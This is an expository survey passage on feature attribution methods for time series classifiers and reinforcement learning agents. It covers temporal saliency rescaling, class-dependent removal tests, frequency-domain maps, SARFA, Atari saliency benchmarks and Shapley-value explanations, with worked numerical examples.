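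$$\mathbb{E}\,|R_j| = |w_j|\;\mathbb{E}\,|x_j| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^{2}\right] = w_j^2$$

The two quantities rank the inputs in the same order if the inputs have similar average sizes. Otherwise, their rankings can differ. For example, changing a sensor's units from metres to millimetres and dividing its weight by 1,000 leaves the first quantity unchanged but divides the second by a million.

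## Explaining a time series classifier

A time series classifier takes measurements made over time and assigns a label, such as "abnormal rhythm" for a heart trace. Its input is a grid with a row for each channel (one sensor or measured quantity) and a column for each moment. An attribution method scores every cell. Methods designed for photographs therefore work on sensor data with almost no changes, but the scores are harder to get right and to check.

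A user of a sensor map needs to know both when something happened and which sensor recorded it, and a map can be right about one and wrong about the other. Zero is also a poor way to represent absence, because researchers often standardise each series so that zero is its average reading. If a heart skips a beat and the trace stays at its average level where a spike should be, integrated gradients with a zero baseline must give those readings a score of zero, even though the missing beat is the evidence. The same happens to the black ball in a picture where black is coded as 0.

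Neighbouring readings are also strongly correlated, so deleting one removes little information. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that a cardiologist looks at whole waves, which have names and clinical meanings, and learns little from being told that "sample 137 was important". Few people can judge an attribution map of sensor data by eye, so researchers have relied heavily on artificial data in which they know where the evidence is.

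### Right moment, wrong channel

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 synthetic datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, using ten layouts and seven kinds of random background. Each series was a grid of 50 channels by 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to the informative cells in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. These cells could form a box in the middle of the grid, a box that moved between examples, a few time steps across most channels, or a few channels across most time steps. They filled more than 35% of the grid in the largest layouts and less than 5% in the sparsest. The researchers also turned handwritten digits into series with 28 channels and 28 time steps.

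They trained four networks: an LSTM, an LSTM with added attention to earlier inputs, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides its filters along the time axis. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. The ten attribution methods included gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, occlusion and several approximations of Shapley values, with random scores as a control.

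Ismail and colleagues had generated the background themselves, so in the removal test they could replace the highest-scored cells with fresh draws from it and avoid off-distribution inputs. They also measured precision, the share of the selected cells' total score that belonged to informative cells, and recall, the share of the informative cells' total score that belonged to selected cells.

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. On the LSTM, removing the highest-scored cells reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Across the benchmark, methods usually found the informative moments but gave high scores to nearly every channel at those moments. In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not indicate a correct map.

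Ismail and colleagues also gave the same grids to an ordinary image network, whose filters cover both axes. Its maps highlighted the informative cells, while the TCN's maps spread across the channels. When they fed a digit to the TCN as one channel of 784 steps, the map was clear, but even two channels of 392 steps made it harder to read. The failure therefore depends on how a network combines channels and time, as well as on the attribution method. They do not recommend treating sensor data as pictures, because doing so often makes the classifier worse, and they do not identify the exact mathematical cause of the failure.

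### Temporal saliency rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method R. It sets all channels at moment t to zero, recomputes the whole map, and adds up the absolute changes in the scores. It then does the same for each single cell at the moments that matter, and multiplies the two results:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(X_{\setminus t})\big|, \qquad \Delta_{i,t} = \sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(X_{\setminus (i,t)})\big|, \qquad \text{score}_{i,t} = \Delta_t\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

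Take two channels, A and B, and three moments. Suppose the network adds the channels at each moment, squares the sums and adds up the squares:

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{3} (a_t + b_t)^2$$

The gradient for either channel at moment t is 2(a_t + b_t), so it can never tell the channels apart.

| | A, t = 1 | A, t = 2 | A, t = 3 | B, t = 1 | B, t = 2 | B, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
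| Gradient | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Change when the whole moment is zero | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Change when this cell is zero | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled score | 0 | 144 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

At the second moment, the gradient gives both channels a score of 6, although only A has a nonzero reading. Setting A's reading to zero lowers both gradients from 6 to 0, a total change of 12. Setting B's reading to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. The rescaled scores are 144 for A and 0 for B. A user who ignores moments with a time score below 5 would keep only A's reading of 3.

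Gradient times input would also have separated the channels in this simple case. But in the trained networks, integrated gradients often failed to separate them too. On the TCN, rescaling raised the gradient's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for the fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving one. Rescaling also improved the maps of most other methods, but not those of SmoothGrad.

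The rescaled scores can also miss readings that matter. A reading of zero always gets a score of zero, so the missing heartbeat would still go undetected. If the output is a linear function of the readings, its gradients are constant, and rescaling them gives every cell a score of zero, however much the output depends on it.

The procedure is also slow, since a 50-by-50 grid can require 2,550 extra maps. A faster version masks each moment once and each channel once, which takes 100 extra maps. In the example, it would give A 192 and B 48 at the second moment, because B's reading at the first moment raises B's score throughout the series. *WinTSR* (2024) adapts the idea to windows of time and extends the tests to newer networks, including pretrained foundation models, and to tasks that predict a number.

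Sparse evidence remains difficult for many methods. *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine sets of scores on four artificial datasets with known informative segments. One set came from Dynamask, which learns a mask over the series to show what matters at each time step. On the dataset with short, localised evidence, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.199 for random scores, 0.148 for gradients, 0.207 for Dynamask and 0.256 for integrated gradients. On a dataset with added distractor patterns, integrated gradients did much better, at 0.734 against 0.392 for random scores.

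Xie and colleagues' own classifier came first on both, with 0.584 and 0.799. It computes each class score as a sum of contributions from segments, so users can read the contributions directly instead of estimating them afterwards. The sum is exact, but each contribution also depends on the other segments, because the network compares each segment with the average of all segments and makes the segment weights add up to one. Deleting a segment can therefore change the output by more or less than its contribution.

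### A removal test that works for only one class

Real recordings seldom come with known answers, so researchers usually use removal tests, which can fail for an entire class. Suppose a classifier takes readings between 0 and 1 and outputs A if their mean exceeds 0.5 and B otherwise. The series (1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) has a mean of 0.68, so the output is A. Replacing one of the 1s with zero lowers the mean to 0.48 and changes the output to B. Replacing both 0.2s with zero lowers the mean only to 0.6, so the output stays A. For this series, the test correctly gives a high score to an attribution map that ranks the large readings first.

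The classifier labels the series (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) as B. Replacing readings with zero can only lower the mean, so the output stays B whatever order they are replaced in, and a perfect attribution map gets the same result as a random one. Replacing readings with 1 would reverse the problem, since it could change a B label but never an A label.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found large differences between classes in trained networks. They tested five attribution methods on two convolutional networks and four standard datasets, with up to 300 test examples per class. They replaced up to half of each series in steps of 2%, using zero, noise, local averages, several transformations and constants from −2 to 2. Their degradation score is the removal gap that You and colleagues used for BERT, computed on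 the predicted class's probability.

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the order made no difference. In the example above, replacing two readings gives a score of 1 for the series labelled A and 0 for the one labelled B. The average of 0.5 seems good, although the test was uninformative for half of the data.

Baer and colleagues expose such gaps by subtracting a penalty from the score. For two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their average scores. When the penalty is applied in full and the classes are the same size, the penalised score equals the lower of the two averages. In one experiment on FordA, a dataset with two classes of nearly equal size, occlusion scored 0.205 before the penalty and −0.001 after it, so one class must have averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero.

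The replacement value could even reverse the result. On Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from chip manufacturing, occlusion scored 0.278 with zeros and −0.204 with random noise on the same network. Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate particular values with particular classes, as the mean classifier does with zero. They also cite an earlier benchmark by Schlegel and colleagues, who tried 16 kinds of replacement and found that on most datasets no more than 60% of examples ever changed label.

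Training the network on altered series can make replacement values less unusual as inputs. Baer and colleagues describe Turbé and colleagues' *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2023) as taking this approach. It is similar to Hase and colleagues' remedy for text and has the same drawback for a network already in use. It also can't help the mean classifier, for which zeros were never unusual inputs. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) examines how the drops in a network's score vary between examples as well as their average size, which is a more direct way to notice the problem.

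### When removal and the known answer disagree

A low removal score for one class could mean that the test has failed or that the maps for that class are worse. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tried to separate these explanations with artificial data. Each series had 150 readings of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Class 1 had the same pattern as class 0, but twice as high in four of the eight datasets and twice as long in the other four.

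The researchers trained two networks on each dataset and used gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to compute attribution maps for 300 test series. They compared the maps with the pattern's true position, correcting for its length, and ran a removal test that replaced values with zeros and with noise. The maps for class 1 scored better against the true positions in seven of the eight datasets, but the maps for class 0 scored better on the removal test in six. For individual series, the average rank correlation between the two results was low, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29.

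This is a strong reason not to treat a removal score as a measure of whether the map has found the right pattern. But checking the map against the pattern's known position can also mislead. A network that separates short patterns from long ones has to detect where a short pattern stops, so some of the evidence for class 0 is in the noise beyond its end. The check counts high scores there as mistakes. Baer and colleagues also note that for raised levels, the maps seemed to concentrate on the points where the level changed. A network may need only those points, but the check treats the whole raised stretch as the correct answer.

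### Contributions that cancel

Removing several readings together can hide their individual effects, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose an output of 0.5 includes contributions of +0.4, −0.4, +0.1 and +0.1 from four readings. A correct ranking by strength puts the first two on top, but removing both leaves the output at 0.5. An incorrect ranking that starts with the last two lowers the output to 0.3, so it scores better on the removal test.

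Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, propose removing readings one at a time and adding up the absolute changes along the way. For a single output, their cumulative prediction difference is

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big|f(x_k) - f(x_{k+1})\big|$$

where x_k is the series without its k highest-scored readings. They add the changes across all class probabilities when there are several. In the example, the output moves from 0.5 to 0.1 and back to 0.5, for a total of 0.8. The bad ranking now gets only 0.2.

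The effect was large on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records from which a network predicted whether patients would die. Jang and colleagues ranked the same integrated gradients by strength and by signed score, then removed the top 10% of readings under each ranking. The strength ranking left 97.4% of predictions unchanged and the signed ranking 85.5%, so the signed ranking looked far better. On the cumulative measure, the strength ranking did better, scoring 0.342 against 0.248.

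Both rankings are valid, but for different purposes. Ranking by signed score identifies the evidence for a prediction, and removing that evidence all at once is a fair test. If the goal is to find which readings influenced the output in either direction, they should be ranked by strength and not removed all at once. Jang and colleagues warn that a method designed to alternate between positive and negative readings could inflate the cumulative measure. The measure also counts every change in the output, including changes that occur because a half-deleted series is unlike the network's training data.

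The paper's attribution method, also called TIMING, changes the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input. With a zero baseline, the usual path scales all readings up together, so it never shows what happens when the relationship between earlier and later readings breaks down. TIMING scales randomly chosen segments up from zero, keeps the rest of the series at its real values, and averages the gradients over many such choices. The scores no longer have to add up to the change in output.

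On MIMIC-III, TIMING's cumulative score was 0.366, against 0.342 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.052 for Dynamask. The top two scores each had a standard error of 0.021, so the gain over integrated gradients is small. The gain was much larger on a dataset of boiler sensors, where the score rose from 0.752 to 1.578. But Extrmask, a method that learns which readings to mask, was better at finding known patterns in one artificial dataset. Its area under the precision curve was 0.978, compared with 0.926 for TIMING. Extrmask's cumulative score there was lower than TIMING's, so the removal test and the known answers again ranked the two methods differently.

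### Maps in time and maps in frequency

Any time series can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies, so a user can score the waves instead of the readings. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) does this without retraining the network. It adds an inverse Fourier transform in front of the network, which converts wave strengths back into readings. Ordinary attribution methods can then score the wave strengths as inputs.

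They built an artificial dataset in which either a short distinctive shape or a particular frequency could reveal the class, and gave each training series only one of these clues. For a test series with both clues, DeepLIFT's map over time highlighted the shape, while its map over frequencies highlighted the frequency. A wave at that frequency stretches across the whole series, so the map over time spreads its credit thinly over every reading, which makes it easy to overlook.

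To detect such mismatches, Rezaei and colleagues borrowed the uncertainty principle from signal processing. If a series of N readings is non-zero at N_t moments and has N_f non-zero frequency components, then N_t N_f ≥ N. A brief spike contains many frequencies, and a pure wave lasts for the whole series. Attribution maps are rarely exactly zero anywhere, so the test uses a version that tolerates small leftovers:

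$$N_t N_f \;\ge\; N\,\big(1 - (\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_f)\big)^2$$

Here ε is the size of the part of a map that lies outside the chosen moments or frequencies, after scaling the whole map to size 1. With N = 100 and ε = 0.1 for both maps, the bound is 64. If the time map is concentrated on 5 readings and the frequency map on 4 components, the product of these counts is 20. This is below the bound, so the two maps can't be the time and frequency versions of a single pattern.

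With integrated gradients on a ResNet, 95% of the tested forecasts of Australian electricity demand violated the bound, but no examples from FordA did. Plain gradients never violated it on any dataset. LIME violated it nearly everywhere, because the version tested selects only a few inputs, which makes every map look concentrated. In one example, averaging 100 runs of LIME removed this artefact. Maps that satisfy the bound may still highlight different things, so only a violation is informative.

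Rezaei and colleagues interpret some violations of the bound as evidence that the network uses two features. In forecasts of temperature and pedestrian numbers, the time map highlighted the last reading and the frequency map one regular cycle, and they conclude that the network used both. But a much simpler network that uses only one reading could produce the same maps. Suppose a forecaster repeats the last of 100 readings, and the series is a single pure wave. Integrated gradients over time assign all the attribution to the last reading. Over frequencies, they assign it all to that wave, because no other wave is present. The time map uses one reading and the frequency map uses two components (a real wave has a matching pair), so the product of the two counts is 2, which badly violates the bound.

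Both maps are correct, because the time map shows which reading the forecaster used and the frequency map shows which part of the signal gave that reading its value. A user can test whether a real forecaster also uses the cycle by keeping the last reading fixed, changing the earlier ones and running the network again. Frequency maps can still reveal things that time maps obscure. Rezaei and colleagues trained networks to distinguish adults from newborns by their heart and breathing signals. The frequency map revealed that one network was relying on the average level of the signal, while the time map highlighted a short unusual shape.

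### Choosing the settings and the check

The baseline should match the user's question. Zero suits an engineer who wants to know what would happen if a broken sensor reported zero. For a heart trace, a realistic substitute is usually better. Menadjiev and colleagues generate a substitute for each missing wave from a statistical model of its possible shapes. They then calculate Shapley-like scores for whole waves and for facts such as the patient's age. The choice of substitute also strongly affects the evaluation. On one artificial dataset, their method's faithfulness score was 0.872 when the test filled gaps with generated signal and −0.184 when it used a neutral filler unlike the training data.

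A user should therefore state the replacement value and try more than one, including values likely to push the output towards different classes. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) sets a good example by defining its deletion test separately for three replacements: zeros, uniform values and averages from the training data.

Segments should be long enough that a network can't easily guess the missing readings from their neighbours, but short enough to separate events that an expert would treat differently. If one segment contains both a spike that supports the label and a dip that opposes it, their contributions may cancel. When experts already divide a signal into named parts, as cardiologists do, those parts make natural segments. Segment length made little difference to TIMING's cumulative score on MIMIC-III, which stayed between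 0.345 and 0.366 across 12 settings, but the researchers did not test whether a doctor would draw the same conclusions from each map.

A time map suits brief events, and a frequency map suits regular cycles. If the user doesn't know which to expect, computing both is worthwhile. Using the same attribution method for both prevents a difference between methods from being mistaken for a difference between domains.

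Which check to trust also depends on the question. If the user wants to know whether a prediction depends on a particular stretch of the recording, removal is the more relevant test, provided that the replacement is realistic and can change the predicted class. The user should look at the result for that class, since an average over classes may hide a test that cannot fail. If the user wants to know whether a method can find a certain kind of pattern, it is better to add a known pattern of that kind to real recordings, train the same type of network on them, and see whether the map highlights both the right moment and the right channel. Success supports the choice of method, but it does not show that the network already in use relies on the right pattern.

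## Explaining an action chosen by a reinforcement learning policy

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a time series classifier labels a recording that already exists. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Attribution maps usually explain a single action.

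At each step, the agent is in a state s, which consists of features such as the pixels of a game screen or the angles of a robot's joints. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value V(s) is the expected return (total future reward) from s if the agent follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and then follows the policy. Some agents learn action values and take the action with the highest one, while others learn the policy directly.

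A user can therefore ask why the agent chose an action or why it expects to do well. A feature can matter a lot for one question and not at all for the other, but many attribution maps show both kinds of feature together.

### Blurring the screen

Most of the evidence comes from agents that play Atari 2600 games from the screen image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents on six Atari games. Each agent's network had an actor that gives the policy, a critic that estimates the state value, and an LSTM that carries information from earlier frames.

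To score a location, they blurred a small patch around it in the current frame and left all earlier frames unchanged. If I is the series of frames and I′ is the altered series, the scores for the actor and the critic are

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|u(I) - u(I')\big\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

where u is the list of raw action scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. They did this for every fifth pixel in each direction. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without adding the sharp edges of a grey patch.

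The researchers also tested the maps by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed which action a strong agent would take, then training new agents to imitate that agent. Control agents received random hints. Both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games tested. When 31 students compared a hint-reading agent with a control agent, the share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

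This is good evidence that the maps can reveal reliance on a conspicuous feature. They also helped Greydanus and colleagues find a real fault in the rewards for Ms. Pac-Man. In the maps, a weak agent appeared not to be tracking the ghosts. The researchers then checked the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### A large change and a different choice

Suppose an agent can move left, move right or wait, and always takes the action with the highest value. Hiding object A lowers all three values by 2, so the agent takes the same action as before. Hiding object B barely changes the values, but it makes the agent switch to moving right.

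| | Nothing hidden | A hidden | B hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of left, right, wait | 5.0, 4.8, 1.0 | 3.0, 2.8, −1.0 | 4.9, 5.0, 1.0 |
| Chosen action | left | left | right |
| Half the sum of squared changes | | 6.0 | 0.025 |
| Fall in the value of left | | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Fall in left's lead over right | | 0 | 0.3 |
| SARFA score | | 0 | 0.14 |

The squared difference gives A a score 240 times as high as B's, although only B affects the choice. A could be a bonus that the agent will collect whatever it does next, and B an obstacle on the right. The bonus would explain why the agent expects a high return, but not why it moved left. The contrastive target "value of left minus value of right" correctly ranks B above A as an explanation of the move.

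Greydanus and colleagues' actor map has the same weakness, even though it is meant to explain the policy. Adding 2 to every raw action score leaves the probabilities unchanged but still produces a squared difference. The researchers chose raw scores because these gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to explain only the chosen action â. It turns the action values into shares and measures how far the share of â falls when the tester hides a feature, which changes the state from s to s′:

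$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If all the values rise or fall equally, Δp is zero. SARFA also gives less credit to features that affect the other actions. It computes the shares again without â, and measures how much they change with the KL divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

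$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In the example, hiding B lowers left's share from 0.544 to 0.471, so Δp is 0.074. The balance between the other two actions hardly changes, so K is close to 1 and the score is 0.14.

SARFA scores depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every action value by 10 and does not change the agent's choices, but it raises B's score from 0.14 to 0.76. Scores from games with different reward scales are therefore not comparable.

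The factor K can also lower the score of a feature that explains why the agent avoids an action. Suppose moving right is worth 5, waiting is worth 2, and moving left is worth −5 because an enemy is there. Without the enemy, moving left would be worth 6 and the agent would do that instead, so the enemy is the reason it moves right. But masking the enemy changes the relative values of moving left and waiting so much that K falls to 0.13. The enemy's score is only 0.22, compared with 0.81 if K were 1. A contrastive target is better suited to the question "why not left?"

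Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on chess, treating each square of the board as a feature and hiding it by removing its piece. Forty experienced players tried to solve 15 puzzles. They solved 72% with SARFA's maps and 57% with no map. They did worse than with no map when given squared-difference maps (41%) or maps based on the fall in the chosen action's value (25%).

SARFA's maps explained moves by Stockfish, a strong chess program, so a good map worked as a hint. The experiment shows that the maps helped people, but it doesn't show that they were faithful to the program. Because the method works by removing pieces, the maps also can't highlight an empty square or an open line, even when it is the reason for a move.

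### Five methods on four game-playing agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested faithfulness without human judgement. They trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn action values, to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. On 1,000 states from each game, they compared SARFA, occlusion, LIME, RISE and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.

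In the randomisation test, most of the maps changed clearly, but the blur maps changed little when only the output layer was randomised. The scoring formula caused this, not the blur, because replacing the blur with black circles made no real difference, while scoring only the chosen action instead of all the actions made the maps far more sensitive to the output layer.

For an insertion test, Huber and colleagues started with a fully altered screen and restored it 84 pixels at a time. They measured both the value of the originally chosen action and its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which leaves out how good the state is in general. In the worked example, hiding A lowers the state value from 5 to 3 but leaves all three advantages unchanged.

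The table shows the average area under the insertion curve for two of the games. The altered pixels were either black or random.

| Game, target, altered pixels | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, value, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
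| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite, value, black | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite, value, random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite, advantage, random | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

When the test used black pixels, occlusion was best for the value and SARFA was best for the advantage, as their formulas would suggest. When it used random pixels, both did worse than a random map. These versions of occlusion and SARFA used black patches to produce their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey patches, its result for the value in Ms. Pac-Man with random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its results with black pixels fell to about the level of a random map.

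Each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change, and the insertion test favors maps made with a similar change. The tuning covered 4,918 parameter settings, yet no method did well on all four measures. The results also varied widely between states, often by as much as the averages. In Breakout, versions of LIME led on most measures.

None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted the score display, while the other methods' maps regularly did. This supports the distinction between value and choice, because a high score is a good sign of a state's value but need not affect which way to move.

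### Testing what people conclude from the maps

Claims based on saliency maps usually go beyond saying which pixels the agent is sensitive to. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them cited saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Researchers treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on in all 46 claims, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. Only three claims had further evidence, which came from more maps of additional runs in one case and from changing the picture to see how the agent would respond in the other two. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that a diver was "misunderstood as an enemy".

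Atrey and colleagues recommend making claims testable by stating which objects are highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour results. The tester then changes the state of the game. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets researchers move bricks or enemies. Because the game draws the new screen itself, the result is a frame the game could produce, unlike a partly blurred one.

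They tested three claims with gradient, blur and object-masking maps of their own agents.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top, where it can break many bricks quickly. Attribution maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. But it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle left, but the highlight around the tunnel still did not match the original. The highlight depended on the tunnel's location, which contradicts the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

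In the maze game Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own figure. Perhaps the agent had memorised a route and used the score to track its progress. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one number, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlight on the score stayed almost the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlight ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

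The loss of reward suggests that the agent used the display, as the map indicated. However, the strength of the highlight did not show which changes would hurt the agent's performance, and could not show what the agent used the score for.

In Amidar, enemies seemed to be highlighted more strongly as they approached the agent, suggesting that the agent had learned to spot nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and highlighting was statistically significant for only two of the five enemies, and in opposite directions (0.12 and −0.28). Moving the enemies closer or farther away did not produce the apparent pattern. The correlations were then all between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant.

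Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools that people can use to form hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment, and that the maps shouldn't be treated as explanations. The results justify this advice, but they don't show that the maps were unfaithful. If a network responds to a tunnel only when it is on one side of the screen, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The tunnel test refuted what people had inferred from the map, but the map itself may have been accurate.

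### Following attention through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine maps with the experiments that Atrey and colleagues found missing. They add up the relevance scores within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and call that object's share of the total the agent's "attention" to it. This is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer. They compute these shares throughout training on the same set of inputs, so any change must come from the network's weights.

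They trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents moved their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle before their results noticeably improved. DQN and a variant called QR-DQN later ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while A2C and PPO, which learn a policy and a state value together, ended with about 20%. QR-DQN earned about as much reward as A2C and PPO, so performance alone would not have revealed this difference.

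The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

Attention shares alone do not show whether the bricks influence which action the agents choose or only how they value the state. A DQN outputs values, and the remaining bricks indicate how much reward is still available, so high attention to them could reflect the state's value. But the reward collapse in the colour test could happen only if the agents acted differently, so the bricks must have affected their choices too.

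The relevance rule used for the Atari games keeps only positive contributions, so its maps may barely depend on a network's later layers. But Beylier and colleagues repeated the main comparisons using gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps, and these also showed that DQN and QR-DQN rely on the bricks.

Another experiment added a second ball to Pong. One group of agents received no reward for this ball, and another received a reward each time it bounced off the agent's paddle. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both, agents mostly went for the one that had received more attention. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still paid it some attention and sometimes played it. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change these preferences.

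### Policies that receive more than pictures

Many policies receive named quantities instead of pixels, or a mixture of both. Beylier and colleagues also studied a simulated arm that receives camera images along with its own joint angles and forces. It had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agents paid more attention to the joint angles and forces than to the images, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the agents could learn their positions. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm paid significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009). However, these agents scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the others, so some of the difference in attention may come from how well each group had learned the task.

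With only a few named features, it is possible to compute exact Shapley values. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, did this for small games and found that the choice of target can completely change the answer. When some features are missing, their method averages the policy over the states s′ that the agent visits and that match the known features s_C:

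$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\;\pi(a \mid s')$$

This avoids off-distribution inputs because every s′ is a state the agent encounters. However, a feature the policy never uses can receive credit if it is correlated with one the policy does use.

In one game, an agent on a small grid should move north from every square. The expected return is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's position would predict 8.5. Learning that it is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not they know its column, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5 for the *predicted* return. But the row contributes nothing to the agent's *actual* return, because the agent moves north with or without this information.

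Conversely, a square can determine the player's move and still get no credit when Shapley values are used to explain the value function. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so the value function always predicts zero and every square gets a Shapley value of zero. Yet the player may be making a blocking move because of two of the opponent's marks, and would lose without seeing them.

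Explaining the policy also doesn't show whether a feature helps the agent perform better. Beechey and colleagues imagine a car that turns left when it sees a road sign and right when it does not, at a junction where both routes are equally short. The sign determines which way the car turns, but doesn't help it arrive sooner. They therefore propose a third target for explanation, performance, which measures how the return changes when the agent itself has to act without a feature.

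In a taxi game, this target showed that knowing one feature, the destination, lowered performance before the taxi picked up its passenger. An agent that knew the destination but not where the passenger was waiting was more likely to drive towards the destination too early.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call the three targets behaviour, outcomes and predictions. They also show how much the scores depend on what the agent would do with missing information. Suppose an agent driving a car reads a road sign that gives a direction and a distance, then turns right. If it would turn at random without the direction, the direction gets a score of 0.5 for the right turn and the distance gets 0. If either piece alone would be enough for it to turn right, each gets 0.25. The agent behaves the same way in both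 cases when it can read the whole sign, so watching it drive normally cannot show which explanation is correct.

For larger problems, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops approximations for all three targets by training models to share the computation across states.

### What a single frame leaves out

A saliency map of the current frame can miss information that the agent remembers. When Greydanus and colleagues studied a strong Pong agent, the map highlighted almost nothing but the agent's paddle as the ball approached, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of actions that exploited its predictable opponent. But the agent's LSTM may also have remembered the ball's path from earlier frames. If so, blurring the ball in one frame would have little effect, because the memory and the current frame hold redundant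 information. Blurring the ball in all recent frames would help distinguish these explanations.

They did make a first attempt to study memory by shrinking the LSTM's stored values by 1% and measuring the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the policy may be more sensitive to any change at that moment, so the result does not isolate the role of memory.

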